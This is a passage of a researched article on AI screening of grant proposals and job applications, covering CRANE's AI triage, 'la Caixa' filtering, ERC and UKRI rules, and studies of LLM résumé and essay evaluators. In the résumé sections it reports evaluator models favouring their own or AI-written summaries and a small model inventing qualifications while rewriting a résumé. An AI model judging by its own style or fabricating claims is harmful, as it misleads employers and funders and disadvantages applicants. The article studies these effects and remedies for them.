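An AI tool then rejected half the proposals before any person had assessed them. By 25 September, Times Higher Education was reporting academics' dismay. Within two weeks, CRANE promised to redo the review and reassess all the applications, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

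It is unclear what the tool scored. In the call, CRANE set out seven criteria for its reviewers and panel:

- fit to the call
- research quality and novelty
- importance of the security problem
- deliverability
- outputs and legacy
- value for money
- responsible research

It did not specify which of them the tool would use, or whether the tool would read the financial summary as well as the proposal. In early December, CRANE's *Calls and Funding* page listed the call as closed and did not mention the triage or the reassessment.

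The answer matters because some of these criteria are much easier for a model to check than others. To judge fit, a model can compare the proposal with the call, and AI reviewers in Thorne and colleagues' experiment caught mismatches of that kind more often than any other flaw. Deliverability depends on whether the team can do what it promises. A model that has only the proposal must rely on the applicants' own claims about that, and a confident description of the team is easy to write. If CRANE's tool filtered out only projects that had nothing to do with cybersecurity, the triage was fairly defensible, although half would be a surprisingly large share to fail for that reason.

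CRANE's warning was also easy to misread. Many applicants would have taken "initial assessment" to mean help for the reviewers, since CRANE promised in the same sentence that reviewers would answer for their reviews. But no person reviewed the applications that the tool rejected, so no reviewer could answer for those reviews. The panel could still make the final ranking, but only of the half that the tool had let through.

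### How many strong applications a filter loses

CRANE's tool may have been better or worse than the models in the British study, but the study's figures give a rough idea of what happens when a funder relies on a weak filter. Suppose the filter's scores correlate with average reviewer scores at 0.26, as Gemma's did, and both sets of scores are normally distributed. The middle column below gives the share of the reviewers' top-scoring tenth of applications that the filter would reject.

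| Share of all applications rejected | Top tenth lost to the filter | Top tenth lost to a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 10% |
| 25% | 12% | 25% |
| 50% | 32% | 50% |

The filter beats a lottery at every level. A funder that uses it to reject a tenth of its applications loses very few of the ones its reviewers would have liked best, but a funder that rejects half loses nearly a third of them. This gives some support to Yusuf and colleagues' suggestion that AI scores might help identify the weakest proposals for quick rejection. They didn't test that use directly, though. A correlation across all the applications doesn't measure how well a model recognises the very worst ones, so the real losses could differ from those in the table.

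### "la Caixa" and the right to reinstate

The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona, which funds biomedical research, uses AI to reject a much smaller share of applications and has people check the AI's choices. *When AI rejects your grant proposal* reports that the foundation uses three algorithms, trained on successful past applications, to predict which new ones have little chance of success. The models in the British study instead followed written criteria.

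In one round, the algorithms flagged 122 of 714 applications. Two human reviewers checked these and reinstated 46. The foundation rejected the other 76 and sent the remaining 638 applications to specialist reviewers. Of those 638, 34 won funding.

The reviewers overruled 38% of the algorithms' flags. This figure may overstate the algorithms' error rate, because one favourable reviewer is enough to save an application. According to Sandström and Thelwall, the foundation rejects an application at this stage only if the AI and both reviewers judge it weak. If the two reviewers decided independently, each would need to favour only about 21% of the flagged applications to produce that result, because 1 − 0.79² is about 0.38. Specialist reviewers disagree with one another at least that often.

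The foundation describes the rejected proposals as having "no chance of being finally selected", but its figures can't confirm that because nearly all applications failed. Only 34 of the 714 (4.8%) won funding, so if the foundation had picked 76 at random, about 72 of them would have failed anyway. To measure the harm, the foundation would have to send some of the rejected applications to full review without telling the reviewers which ones they were. It could also count how many of the 46 reinstated applications won.

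The reduction in reviewing work is also modest. Each application normally gets three detailed reviews, so rejecting 76 early avoids 228 of them, about 11% of the total, but the two reviewers have to make 244 quick assessments. This is probably still worthwhile, since a quick assessment takes much less time than a detailed review, and some reviewers had complained about receiving immature proposals.

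Human checks only partly fix the problem with training algorithms on past winners. If those winners tended to write well, the algorithms may have learned to favor good writing, which anyone can now produce with AI. A weak but polished proposal would pass without a flag, and specialist reviewers would spend some time on it. An original project described in clumsy prose might be flagged, and would then need one of two people to notice its merit during a quick read. Human checks of flagged applications still protect that applicant far better than CRANE's procedure would have, provided that the reviewers don't simply defer to the flag.

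### Rules at the European Research Council and UKRI

The European Research Council (ERC)'s *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026), dated 23 March, forbids reviewers to delegate any part of their judgement to AI. Panel members and remote reviewers may not ask an AI system to assess a proposal's merit or to summarise it so they can avoid reading it in full. The ban includes models that run on a reviewer's own computer, so it would apply even if the proposal stayed confidential. Reviewers also may not have AI draft a review for them to edit, or ask it whether they have missed an important point. They may use it to polish or translate their own review and to search for information on the topic, as long as they don't disclose the proposal.

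The ERC's ban removes the risk that an AI evaluator will be swayed by wording, at least where reviewers obey it. Sandström and Thelwall point out that reviewers often use language models even when told not to. The ban also doesn't affect how human reviewers respond to an applicant's AI-polished prose. And it seems to rule out some useful checks, such as having a local model look for contradictions between the budget and the timetable, because the ERC counts asking a model to understand the proposal as delegation.

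UKRI is moving towards AI more cautiously than the EPSRC-funded network. UKRI supports half as many grants as it did seven years ago and receives over 80% more applications, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. It wants to cut processing times by at least half by 2031. In September 2026, it announced eight measures to take effect from October and promised to keep human judgement central to funding decisions.

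Several of the measures reduce the number of written proposals reviewers must read. For example, UKRI will work with universities to limit applications to popular calls, and will put more of its money for government priorities into larger and longer grants. Limits on applications shift some of the selection to universities, which anecdotal evidence suggests are less experienced at parts of it (Salmon, 2026, *the challenges of grant assessment reform*). UKRI will also test a first sift in which its own staff can reject applications. People would make those decisions, but a quick sift may give them no more time to check the facts than a model takes.

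Interviews are the measure most likely to reveal weaknesses that good writing hides. UKRI plans to use them, or other kinds of in-person verification, for higher-risk awards. An applicant who cannot explain the method in a proposal will struggle under questioning, even if an AI described it well on paper. But interviews also reward people who speak well. Wilsdon and Rees want funders to go further and put less weight on written proposals and more on the researchers and their record, according to Times Higher Education.

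UKRI will start testing AI assessment with a retrospective trial, in which it runs AI on past applications and compares the conclusions with the decisions that people made. This is much safer than CRANE's approach because no applicant can lose a grant. But the trial again measures agreement, so a model could do well either by assessing methods carefully or by favoring the same writing style as the reviewers. UKRI could distinguish between these by adding two altered copies of each application, one with the same facts in plainer language and one with the original language and a serious flaw in the budget or method.

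## Résumés rewritten by AI with the qualifications unchanged

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang had nine AI models reword 2,245 human-written résumés without changing the candidates' qualifications. Each model then chose between the human version and its own, and the larger models nearly always chose their own.

### Only the summary changed

The résumés came from LiveCareer, a résumé-building website, and covered 24 occupations. Job seekers had written them before LLMs were in wide use. Xu and colleagues changed only the executive summary, the short paragraph at the top where applicants describe their skills and goals, and left job titles, dates and degrees the same. They deleted the original summary, gave each model the rest of the résumé and asked it to write a new summary of 30 to 80 words.

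Each evaluator then read two summaries in random order, its own and the human-written one, and answered "A" or "B". It did not see the rest of the résumé or a job description, and it could not choose a tie.

This design holds the candidate's qualifications fixed, but the two summaries can still contain different facts. In one of the paper's examples, the human-written summary describes a candidate with a friendly attitude who wants a customer service job. GPT-4-turbo's version lists a degree from Ohio State University, fluency in English and Twi, and top customer satisfaction ratings, all taken from further down the résumé. An evaluator that judged only by checkable facts would also have chosen the AI version.

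Xu and colleagues partly adjust for this with two automated measures of how closely each summary matches the rest of the résumé. They deal with the problem better in a second version of the experiment, where each model revised the existing human summary under instructions to keep every claim, title and number and not to add or exaggerate anything.

Models don't always obey such instructions. The smallest one credited a customer service worker with "driving business growth", which the original doesn't mention. *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (2026) uses a stricter check. A model from a different company compares each rewritten résumé with the original and with lists of what the candidate has and hasn't done. This model checks for invented identity details, claims to things the candidate lacks, dropped qualifiers such as "basic", inflated claims and new claims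 with no support. Xu and colleagues don't describe a claim-by-claim check like this, so some inflation may remain in their revised summaries.

### Measuring self-preference

The simplest measure of self-preference is the difference between two selection rates:

bias = P(chosen | the evaluator wrote it) − P(chosen | a person wrote it)

If an evaluator chooses its own summary in 87 of 100 pairs and the human one in 13, the measured bias is 74 percentage points. But this measure would also be positive for an evaluator with no favouritism if its summaries were better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) raises the same objection to win rates in general.

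Xu and colleagues therefore add a second measure that counts only the summaries that deserved to win:

adjusted bias = P(chosen | the evaluator wrote it and it is better) − P(chosen | a person wrote it and it is better)

Suppose human readers prefer the AI summary in 60 of those 100 pairs and the human summary in 40. The evaluator chooses its own summary in 57 of the 60 (95%) and the human summary in 10 of the 40 (25%). The adjusted bias is the difference, 70 points. An evaluator that agreed with the readers on every pair would score 20 points on the simple measure and zero on the adjusted one.

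Human readers judged only a small sample, so the main results come from a regression on all 2,245 pairs. The regression estimates how strongly each evaluator prefers its own summary after controlling for length, tone, vocabulary, grammar and the two similarity measures. If β is the remaining preference in log-odds, the adjusted bias is (e^β − 1)/(e^β + 1). For GPT-4o, β is 2.305 and e^β is about 10, so the adjusted bias is about 9/11, or 82 percentage points. GPT-4o would choose its own summary over another with the same measured features 91% of the time.

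The figures below are in percentage points. Those for revised summaries apply the same formula to the paper's published coefficients.

| Evaluator | New summary | Revised summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 78 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 64 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68 | 54 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 67 | 63 |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12 | 3 |
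| Llama 3.2 1B | −1 | −6 |

The usually quoted self-preference figures, 67% to 82%, are for the six larger models writing new summaries (earlier drafts gave 68% to 88%). They are differences between two rates and correspond to evaluators choosing their own résumés 83% to 91% of the time. People often misread them. Pagan and colleagues, for example, write that evaluators favour their own résumés 67% to 82% of the time.

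The revised summaries test the effect of wording better because the facts changed less. With these summaries, the average for the six larger models falls from 74 to 58 points, so most of the original result remains, but facts brought forward from the rest of the résumé may explain part of it.

These figures still measure how consistently a model prefers one version, and a tiny preference can be very consistent. Suppose an evaluator would score its own summary just 0.1 points higher on a ten-point scale, and its scores vary by 0.05 points from run to run. If it had to choose, it would pick its own summary about 92% of the time and the other about 8%, a bias of 84 percentage points. But a 0.1-point difference would rarely matter between real candidates, given that strong and moderate CVs differed by 2.25 points in Pagan and colleagues' experiment.

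Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found that when a model chose between two résumés, their order significantly changed which one it selected. Xu and colleagues randomised the order, so order can't have created the bias they found, but it could still affect the result for an employer that compares each pair only once.

### Clearer writing, AI prose or the evaluator's own style

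An evaluator might choose its own summary because the summary is clearer, because the evaluator favours AI prose in general, or because it favours its own style. If the reason is clarity, a good human editor would help an applicant as much as a chatbot. If the evaluator favours AI prose in general, any capable model will do. An applicant needs to guess which model the employer uses only if the evaluator favours its own style.

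Clarity probably explains some of the preference. Xu and colleagues recruited 18 people online to rate summaries for clarity, fluency, coherence, conciseness and overall quality without knowing who had written them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summaries even when these readers preferred the human one. However, the readers weren't recruiters, and each comparison used at most 90 judgements. The regression suggests the same thing with far more data, but its controls are mostly counts of types of words, which don't measure how well a paragraph is organised.

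*Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates quality from favouritism in another way. It compares the score a model gives its own answer with a "gold" judgement that stands in for the answer's true quality, and counts only the excess as bias. For résumés, the gold judgement could come from recruiters who have read the full file.

To separate the other two explanations, Xu and colleagues had models compare their own summaries with another model's. If models mainly favored their own style, each should have strongly preferred its own summaries, but the results were much more mixed. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own, by 39 points before any adjustment and 18 after.

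The two models' verdicts on each other can be combined to remove differences in quality. Suppose both think DeepSeek's summaries are better by q points, and each adds s points for its own style. DeepSeek's measured self-preference is then s + q and GPT-4o's is s − q, so their average is s. The table does this for all three pairs, using the paper's adjusted results:

| Pair and type of summary | First model's self-preference | Second model's self-preference | Average |
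|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, new | 12 | −18 | −3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, new | 16 | 2 | 9 |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, new | 5 | −3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, revised | 23 | −21 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, revised | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, revised | −25 | 33 | 4 |

The averages run from −3 to 9 points. Against human-written summaries, the same three models showed biases of 72 to 82 points for new summaries and 49 to 69 for revised ones. The calculation assumes that both models rate the difference in quality equally, which is only roughly true, but the gap is too large for this to matter much. Most of what the paper calls self-preference looks like a preference for AI-written summaries, regardless of which model wrote them.

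One result seems to count against this. On the pairs that people had judged, Llama 3.3 70B preferred its own summaries to GPT-4o's by 12.9 points. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval less than one point wide, which is implausibly narrow for at most 90 judgements. The true margin of error is probably at least 20 points either way, so this figure is weak evidence.

The scores for Pagan and colleagues' cover letters suggest that some models modestly prefer their own style. When evaluators saw the CV and the letter together, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored its own letters 0.22 points above its average for all writers, GPT-5-mini 0.19 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.14. Other evaluators also liked those letters, and subtracting each writer's general popularity reduces the gaps to roughly 0.12, 0.07 and 0.02 points, respectively. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no self-preference.

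Those preferences also seem to come from ordinary features of the prose. After Pagan and colleagues accounted for measurable features such as length, readability and similarity to the job advertisement, knowing which model wrote a letter added almost nothing to the explanation of the preferences.

Research outside hiring gives more support to the idea that models recognise their own work. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models favoured their own outputs more when they correctly identified them as their own, especially on coding tasks. Familiarity, meaning how predictable the text was to the model, did not fully explain this preference.

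*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed stylistic cues and found no significant self-preference after controlling for quality and each judge's severity. Labelling identical items as the judge's own or another model's did change the scores. Résumés rarely carry such labels, so to favour its own writing, an employer's model would have to recognise its style from a short paragraph.

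### Ten summaries for four interviews

To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlisting 30 times for each of the 24 occupations. Each run used five candidates, with one summary of each candidate written by a human and another by the evaluator. The evaluator then chose four of the ten summaries. An unbiased evaluator would choose two of each kind on average.

Candidates who used the same model as the evaluator to write their résumé summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than those with human-written summaries. The advantage was largest in business occupations such as sales and accounting, and smallest in fields such as agriculture and automobiles.

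The size of the effect depends on what "more likely" means. If 23% and 60% are relative differences, AI summaries took about 2.2 to 2.5 of the four places. If they are differences in percentage points, which is how the paper uses the phrase when it reports the paired comparisons, AI summaries took about 2.5 to 3.2 places.

The five candidates in the simulation did differ somewhat in their qualifications. An evaluator that considered only qualifications would list both versions of the two best candidates, which again gives two human and two AI summaries. The evaluators strayed from that split, so wording sometimes outweighed the differences among the candidates. But those differences may often have been small, since the candidates all came from the same occupation and nobody controlled how much they differed.

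The simulation also provides little evidence about how much applicants gain by using the same model as the employer, because it never included summaries from an AI other than the employer's. The comparisons between models suggest that applicants would get most of the advantage by using any capable model.

### Telling the model to ignore origin, and taking a vote

Xu and colleagues tested two remedies for evaluators that choose between new AI summaries and human ones. In the first, they instructed the evaluator to focus on the quality of the content and not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written a résumé. In the second, they added two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, as evaluators and used the majority choice.

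The last column shows the bias that would remain if two coin tosses replaced the small models. It is a calculation, not a result from the paper.

| Evaluator | No remedy | Origin-blind instruction | Vote of three | Evaluator plus two coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 | 41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 | 36 |

The instruction is easy to add and helped every model, but it helped Llama far more than the other two. It may not have worked by suppressing recognition, because it also included a direction to focus on content. Testing that direction by itself would show which part mattered.

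The vote looks more effective, but much of its effect may come from adding noise. Two voters choosing at random would outvote the main evaluator a quarter of the time, which would halve any preference it has. The smallest model may be choosing close to randomly here, since the regression's measures of style and content explain almost none of its choices.

Noise weakens good judgements as well as bad ones. If an evaluator picks the better-qualified candidate 90% of the time, a majority vote between it and two coin tosses would do so only 70% of the time. Xu and colleagues report how the vote changed the bias, but not how well it still distinguished between candidates, and an employer would need to know both. A panel of strong models would avoid this problem, but if they all favour AI prose, their votes would reinforce the preference.

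### Changing the qualifications as well

Xu and colleagues' pairs establish a wording effect between equal candidates, not a reversal, which needs a crossed test.

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) started from a résumé that met a job's requirements, then removed one to three required qualifications or added one to three preferred ones. The model could choose the better candidate or decline to choose.

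When the résumés differed by one qualification, GPT-5 chose the better candidate in 83% to 90% of pairs, depending on which model had written them. When they differed by three, it did so in 98% or 99%. About nine-tenths of GPT-5's errors across the experiment were refusals to choose, and in the rest it chose the weaker candidate. GPT-4o-mini chose the better candidate in only 50% to 59% of pairs with one difference. Across all the models, accuracy was slightly higher when the difference was an educational credential (85%) than when it was a soft skill such as passion or curiosity (81%).

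Castleman and colleagues also tested reworded résumés with equal qualifications, adding names or affiliations that suggested race and gender. For software engineering jobs, GPT-5 correctly declined to choose in 98% of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4 in 95%, but Llama 3.1 8B did so in only 18%. The contrast with Xu and colleagues' forced choice suggests that strong models may treat reworded résumés as equal when the instructions let them. However, both résumés in each pair were AI-written, so the test doesn't show whether the models would also decline to choose between a human original and an AI revision.

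In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations, some qualified, some borderline and some underqualified. They wrote each résumé in five ways: plain bullet points, a wordier version, paragraphs, AI-polished prose, and text damaged as if by file conversion. They used software to check that the facts had stayed the same, and excluded the five of 510 versions that failed.

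Llama 3.1 8B, the best of the small models tested, gave the stronger candidate the higher score in 78% of pairs. Changing the presentation changed 30% of its decisions, and between 28.5% and 45.6% of the other models' decisions under their main prompts. Not all of these changes were reversals, since some corrected earlier mistakes, some involved ties, and about a fifth of the pairs were equally qualified.

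The results don't show a particular bias toward polish either. In the one model with a published breakdown, file damage changed 47% of decisions and AI polish changed 40%. If Llama judged each version independently and was right 78% of the time, its decision would change in about 34% of pairs, which is close to the real figure. Much of the problem may therefore be unstable scoring, where almost any edit to the text can change the decision.

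Chen and Xiao also gave both candidates in every comparison the same style of résumé, so they never compared a weak candidate with a polished résumé to a strong candidate with a plain one.

Pagan and colleagues did test this kind of mismatch, and theirs is the best crossed test in hiring so far. When evaluators saw only cover letters, those by the most favoured AI writer scored 0.98 points higher than those by the least favoured. The gap between stronger and weaker candidates was 1.89 points, so wording had about 0.52 times as much effect as the facts. On average, this was not enough to lift weaker candidates above stronger ones.

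When evaluators saw the CV as well as the letter, the job, the evaluator and the candidate's own CV score explained 90.6% of the variation in scores. Adding who wrote the letter raised this only to 91.1%. GPT-4o-mini's letters scored 0.44 points above average without the CV and 0.05 below average with it. They echoed the job advertisement more than any other writer's letters did, which seems to raise scores less when the evaluator can see the applicant's career.

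Even a small average effect can keep some people from getting an interview. With GPT-4o-mini as the evaluator, the worst pairing of writing models displaced an extra 3.2 of 25 stronger candidates, compared with the average of 1.8. Pagan and colleagues expect applicants who write without AI to fare even worse. Xu and colleagues' results make that plausible, but it remains untested because every letter in Pagan and colleagues' experiment came from a model.

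Besides good prose and qualifications, the opinions in a résumé can help an applicant. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026), most models favoured résumés that expressed trust in AI over versions that took a professional but sceptical view of it. These effects, too, were limited compared with those of real differences in qualifications.

None of these experiments tested whether an evaluator catches a false claim. Such a test would add a reference or transcript that contradicts the résumé and measure whether the score falls.

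## A teacher-recruitment experiment judged by hiring success

Employers care less about whether rewording changes a score than about whether high-scoring applicants turn out to be good at the job, which few studies measure. Castleman and colleagues point out that earlier work on the accuracy of AI résumé screening compared the models' choices with human ratings or with people an employer had already hired. In *Finding Talent in the Age of AI*, Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2025) instead let GPT-4 decide which applicants an organisation would interview, then recorded who got the job.

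### Six answers and three ways of grading them

The organisation, Lead for Ghana, is a non-profit that places recent graduates in deprived rural schools for two years. Applicants answer six questions, such as what an excellent education is and how they once overcame a challenge, in about 370 words each. An evaluator grades every answer from 1 to 5 against a rubric that applicants don't see. Lead for Ghana invites anyone with a total of 18 or more to a day of in-person assessment.

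In 2023 the researchers randomly assigned 697 eligible applications to three groups. In the first, staff and alumni graded the answers as usual. In the second, GPT-4's grades alone decided who advanced. In the third, a human evaluator graded each answer, then saw GPT-4's grade and, for half of the applications, its reasons. The evaluator then entered a final grade, and the selection used this final grade.

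GPT-4 read the answer, the question, the rubric and some background on the organisation. It had no CV, university marks or references, and it graded each answer separately, so it couldn't compare two answers from the same person. The rubric gives its top leadership grade only to applicants who influenced a large group, for example more than 100 people, but GPT-4 couldn't check whether an applicant had made up that number.

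The assessment day consisted of a problem-solving exercise, a group activity, a mock lesson and an interview, all weighted equally. An average score of 50 out of 100 earned an offer. The essay grades no longer counted. The assessors had not graded the essays and didn't know which group a candidate came from. "Hired" means the applicant accepted the offer.

| | Human only | Human with AI help | AI only |
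|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 194 | 328 | 175 |
| Passed the essay stage | 59.3% | 66.2% | 92.6% |
| Attended the assessment day | 28.4% | 32.9% | 48.0% |
| Received an offer | 20.6% | 25.3% | 38.9% |
| Hired | 14.9% | 16.5% | 26.3% |

After adjusting for differences between the groups, Awuah and colleagues estimate that full automation raised the hiring rate by 10.9 percentage points, a 73% increase over the rate under human grading. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2 to 19 points. Giving human evaluators AI help raised the rate by 1.9 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

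### More interviews or better choices

GPT-4 gave answers an average score of 3.7, compared with 3.0 from people, and rejected only 13 of its 175 applicants. The AI-only group therefore came close to interviewing everyone, and more interviews usually produce more hires, whoever chooses the candidates. Lippens also found, in *Humans vs GPTs*, that GPT models select candidates more liberally than people when both do the same hiring task.

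Among applicants who attended the assessment day, the organisation hired 29 of 55 (53%) from the human-only group and 46 of 84 (55%) from the AI-only group. If the human evaluators had passed 92.6% of their applicants, and the additional applicants had done as well as those they actually passed, the hiring rate would have been about 23%. That increase would account for nearly three-quarters of the unadjusted gain. The experiment had no group in which everyone was invited, so the headline figure doesn't distinguish good screening from almost no screening.

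The extra hires were still worth having because Lead for Ghana leaves posts empty when too few candidates meet its standard. An employer with 300 applicants for one post could not copy this approach.

Comparing equal numbers of top-ranked applicants is fairer, and it is also what the researchers originally planned. The trial's registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Recruitment Screening with Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lists the interview performance of the same number of top candidates in each group as a primary outcome. It does not list hires per applicant. The paper makes the comparison using offers:

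| Applicants compared | Offer rate, human only | Offer rate, AI only |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | 32% | 49% |
| Top 30 | 31% | 57% |
| Top 10 | 33% | 71% |

Leniency can't explain these gaps, since both groups of evaluators passed far more than 50 people. The human evaluators' top 10 did no better than their top 50, while GPT-4's top 10 did much better than its top 50. However, the samples are small, and the gap for the top 10 has a margin of error of about 32 points. Because of tied grades, each top 10 and top 50 also contains more people than its label suggests.

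Essay grades also correlated with assessment-day grades at 0.35 in the AI-only group, compared with 0.07 in the human-only group and 0.16 in the group where humans had AI help. The comparison is slightly unfair to the human evaluators because they rejected 41% of their applicants. This narrowed the range of grades among those who attended, which lowers the correlation. A standard correction raises the figures to about 0.39 for GPT-4 and 0.11 for the human evaluators, so most of the gap remains.

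In a larger comparison, which was less favorable to GPT-4, Awuah and colleagues put the human and AI grades for all 247 people who attended into one regression. GPT-4's grades had the larger coefficient, but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.36, or 0.60 with controls). With controls, each grade helped predict performance even when the other was known, so an average of the two might predict it better than either alone. The evidence that GPT-4's grades predict performance is therefore stronger than the evidence that they predict it better than human grades do.

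GPT-4's advantage, if it has one, may come largely from consistency. Two human evaluators gave the same answer the same grade only 44% of the time, while GPT-4 repeated its own grade about 79% of the time.

### Why good predictions leave room for a wording effect

GPT-4's grades predicted who did well on the assessment day, with a correlation of 0.35 (95% confidence interval roughly 0.15 to 0.53). They would not have done so if GPT-4 had rewarded only elegant prose and elegant prose had nothing to do with the job. This is better evidence against simple style bias than any agreement with human graders, who may favor the same prose, because the assessors in Ghana judged what candidates did in front of them.

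But an evaluator that predicts performance can still respond to wording, so Chen and Xiao treat the two as separate properties of a résumé screener. The Ghanaian essays show how they can coexist. Detection software classed 45% of the answers as AI-generated. About 60% of applicants had at least one such answer, and 32% had AI write the whole application. The AI-generated answers were longer, harder to read, and 55% less likely to include specific information such as the applicant's university. GPT-4 still scored them about 0.45 points higher than other answers.

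Over six answers that comes to 2.7 points, or 0.8 standard deviations of GPT-4's total grades. Yet a bonus of this size would barely show in the correlation with performance. If a share p of the variation in grades comes from a bonus unrelated to merit or to the rest of the grade, then:

correlation without the bonus = correlation with it / √(1 − p)

The number of AI-generated answers per application had a standard deviation of 2.6, so the bonus accounts for about 12% of the variation in total grades. Removing it would raise the correlation only from 0.35 to 0.37.

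The bonus may have been justified, since applicants chose whether to use AI and those who did may have covered more of the rubric. Part of it may also have come from GPT-4 following its instructions. The researchers expanded the organisation's rubric with criteria that GPT-4 had extracted from examples, and these criteria explicitly reward presentation. For the question about an excellent education, the top grade requires "exceptional communication and organization" and "outstanding passion and enthusiasm". Another part could reflect the general preference for AI-written text that Xu and colleagues found in résumé summaries.

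There is little sign that the bonus promoted weaker people. In the AI-only group, where nearly everyone passed, about 43% of applicants with wholly AI-generated applications received an offer, compared with 37% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With a stricter cutoff, people who wrote their own answers would have lost places because of the same bonus to applicants who were probably about as good.

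### Why AI help made so little difference

Human evaluators also graded AI-generated answers higher than other answers, by about 0.28 points. They "discounted" these answers only in the sense that they gave them a smaller bonus than GPT-4 did. Their bonus was similar to GPT-4's at first and shrank as they read more applications, presumably because they came to recognise the style.

When evaluators could see GPT-4's grade and it differed from their own, their final grade still differed from GPT-4's 81% of the time. They moved at least part of the way towards GPT-4's grade in 62% of cases where it was stricter, but in only 23% of cases where it was more generous. If most of the gain from automation came from passing more people, evaluators more often resisted the grades that produced it. Evaluators who could see GPT-4's grade also took 13% to 17% longer per answer than those working without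 AI.

Suspicion of AI-generated text seems to have made this worse. Evaluators with AI help overrode GPT-4 more often on AI-generated answers. Seeing GPT-4's reasons made them more likely to follow it, but only when the applicant had written the answer. In this group, about 16% of applicants with wholly AI-generated applications received an offer, compared with 29% of the others.

### Hiring success and job performance

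The outcome in this experiment is still a human judgement, made in one day. People who write fluently may also speak fluently in a group exercise, so fluency could explain some of the correlation. This is less of a problem for teaching than for most jobs, since explaining things clearly is much of a teacher's work. But Awuah and colleagues have no data on how well the new teachers taught, what their pupils learned or who stayed for the full two years.

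Hiring also depended on the applicants' circumstances. About half of those invited never attended, partly because the organisation set fixed dates at short notice. Roughly three in ten of those offered a job turned it down.

The experiment used the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and the result may depend on that choice. Awuah and colleagues compared its grades with those of three later models, which are now old too. GPT-4o's grades averaged 3.51 per answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 3.49 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's 3.07, barely above the 3.0 that applicants needed to pass. Gemini gave a different grade from GPT-4 on 59% of answers. With Gemini and the same cutoff, the organisation would probably have rejected many more people and lost much of the reported gain. Awuah and colleagues do not report whether the later models' grades predicted performance better.

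Current models are much more capable, which should help an evaluator follow a rubric. But applicants also have better tools. AI-generated answers in 2023 were often vague, but an assistant that has read the applicant's CV can now add specific details, or invent them.

### Application letters once AI makes them cheap

Data from Freelancer.com show that an evaluator's scores can quickly lose their value when applicants change how they write. Galdin and Silbert studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They had a language model, Llama 4 Maverick, score a large share of the proposals from 0 to 18 on nine questions. Five questions asked whether the worker had engaged with the particular job, and these counted double. The other four covered relevant skills, experience, grammar and tone. A proposal that was nearly a copy of another by the same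 worker scored zero on the first five questions.

Before ChatGPT, proposals that workers spent longer on scored higher, although workers spent only a minute and a half on average. Among those hired, workers whose proposals scored three points higher, about one standard deviation, were about five percentage points more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. That link had disappeared in the 2024 data. Proposals from the platform's own AI tool averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT, and the AI-tool proposals that workers spent longer on scored lower. Employers noticed, and improving a proposal by one standard deviation was worth as much as lowering the bid by $15, down from $26.

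The model and its rubric were the same throughout, so the change came from the applications. Only hired workers have ratings, so the data probably understate the link between ratings and scores in both periods. GPT-4's grades in Ghana still had some predictive value even though most applicants used AI, perhaps because use was uneven and the questions were about applicants' own lives. The grades might lose that value if every applicant used a good AI assistant.

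The damage to the market as a whole is less certain. Cui and colleagues examined 5.8 million applications on the same site over eight months in 2023, comparing workers whose membership plan included the AI tool with those whose plan did not. The tool made letters 1.3 standard deviations more tailored, and workers who had tailored theirs least beforehand gained most, which narrowed the differences that employers had relied on. But Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or pay.

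That seems milder than the losses for able workers in Galdin and Silbert's simulation, but the simulation removes the written signal completely, whereas only 17% of the letters in Cui and colleagues' data came from the tool. Real employers could also rely more on workers' records on the platform, which may disadvantage newcomers who have none.

AI writing can make able applicants easier to spot. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* found that in experiments with job candidates and entrepreneurs, AI generally made it harder for evaluators to tell skilled people from less skilled ones. Columbia Business School puts this loss of accuracy at 4% to 9%. But for people from non-English-speaking countries, AI helped experts much more than non-experts, and screening became more accurate. Something similar may have happened in Ghana, where English is the official language but the applicants' recorded mother tongues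 were all local.

Better letters don't always bring more interviews. *Labor market signals* (2026), a study of cover letters, found that AI improved weaker applicants' letters most, but mainly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. It also found that recruiters who learned applicants were using AI valued good letters written by people more highly.

Employers can also ask for evidence that is harder to generate. Galdin suggests live conversations and tests for more valuable jobs, or hiring someone for the first 10% of a project before offering the rest, according to Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* Lead for Ghana's mock lesson also provides such evidence, but only for applicants who get past the essays.

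## Admissions essays before and after ChatGPT

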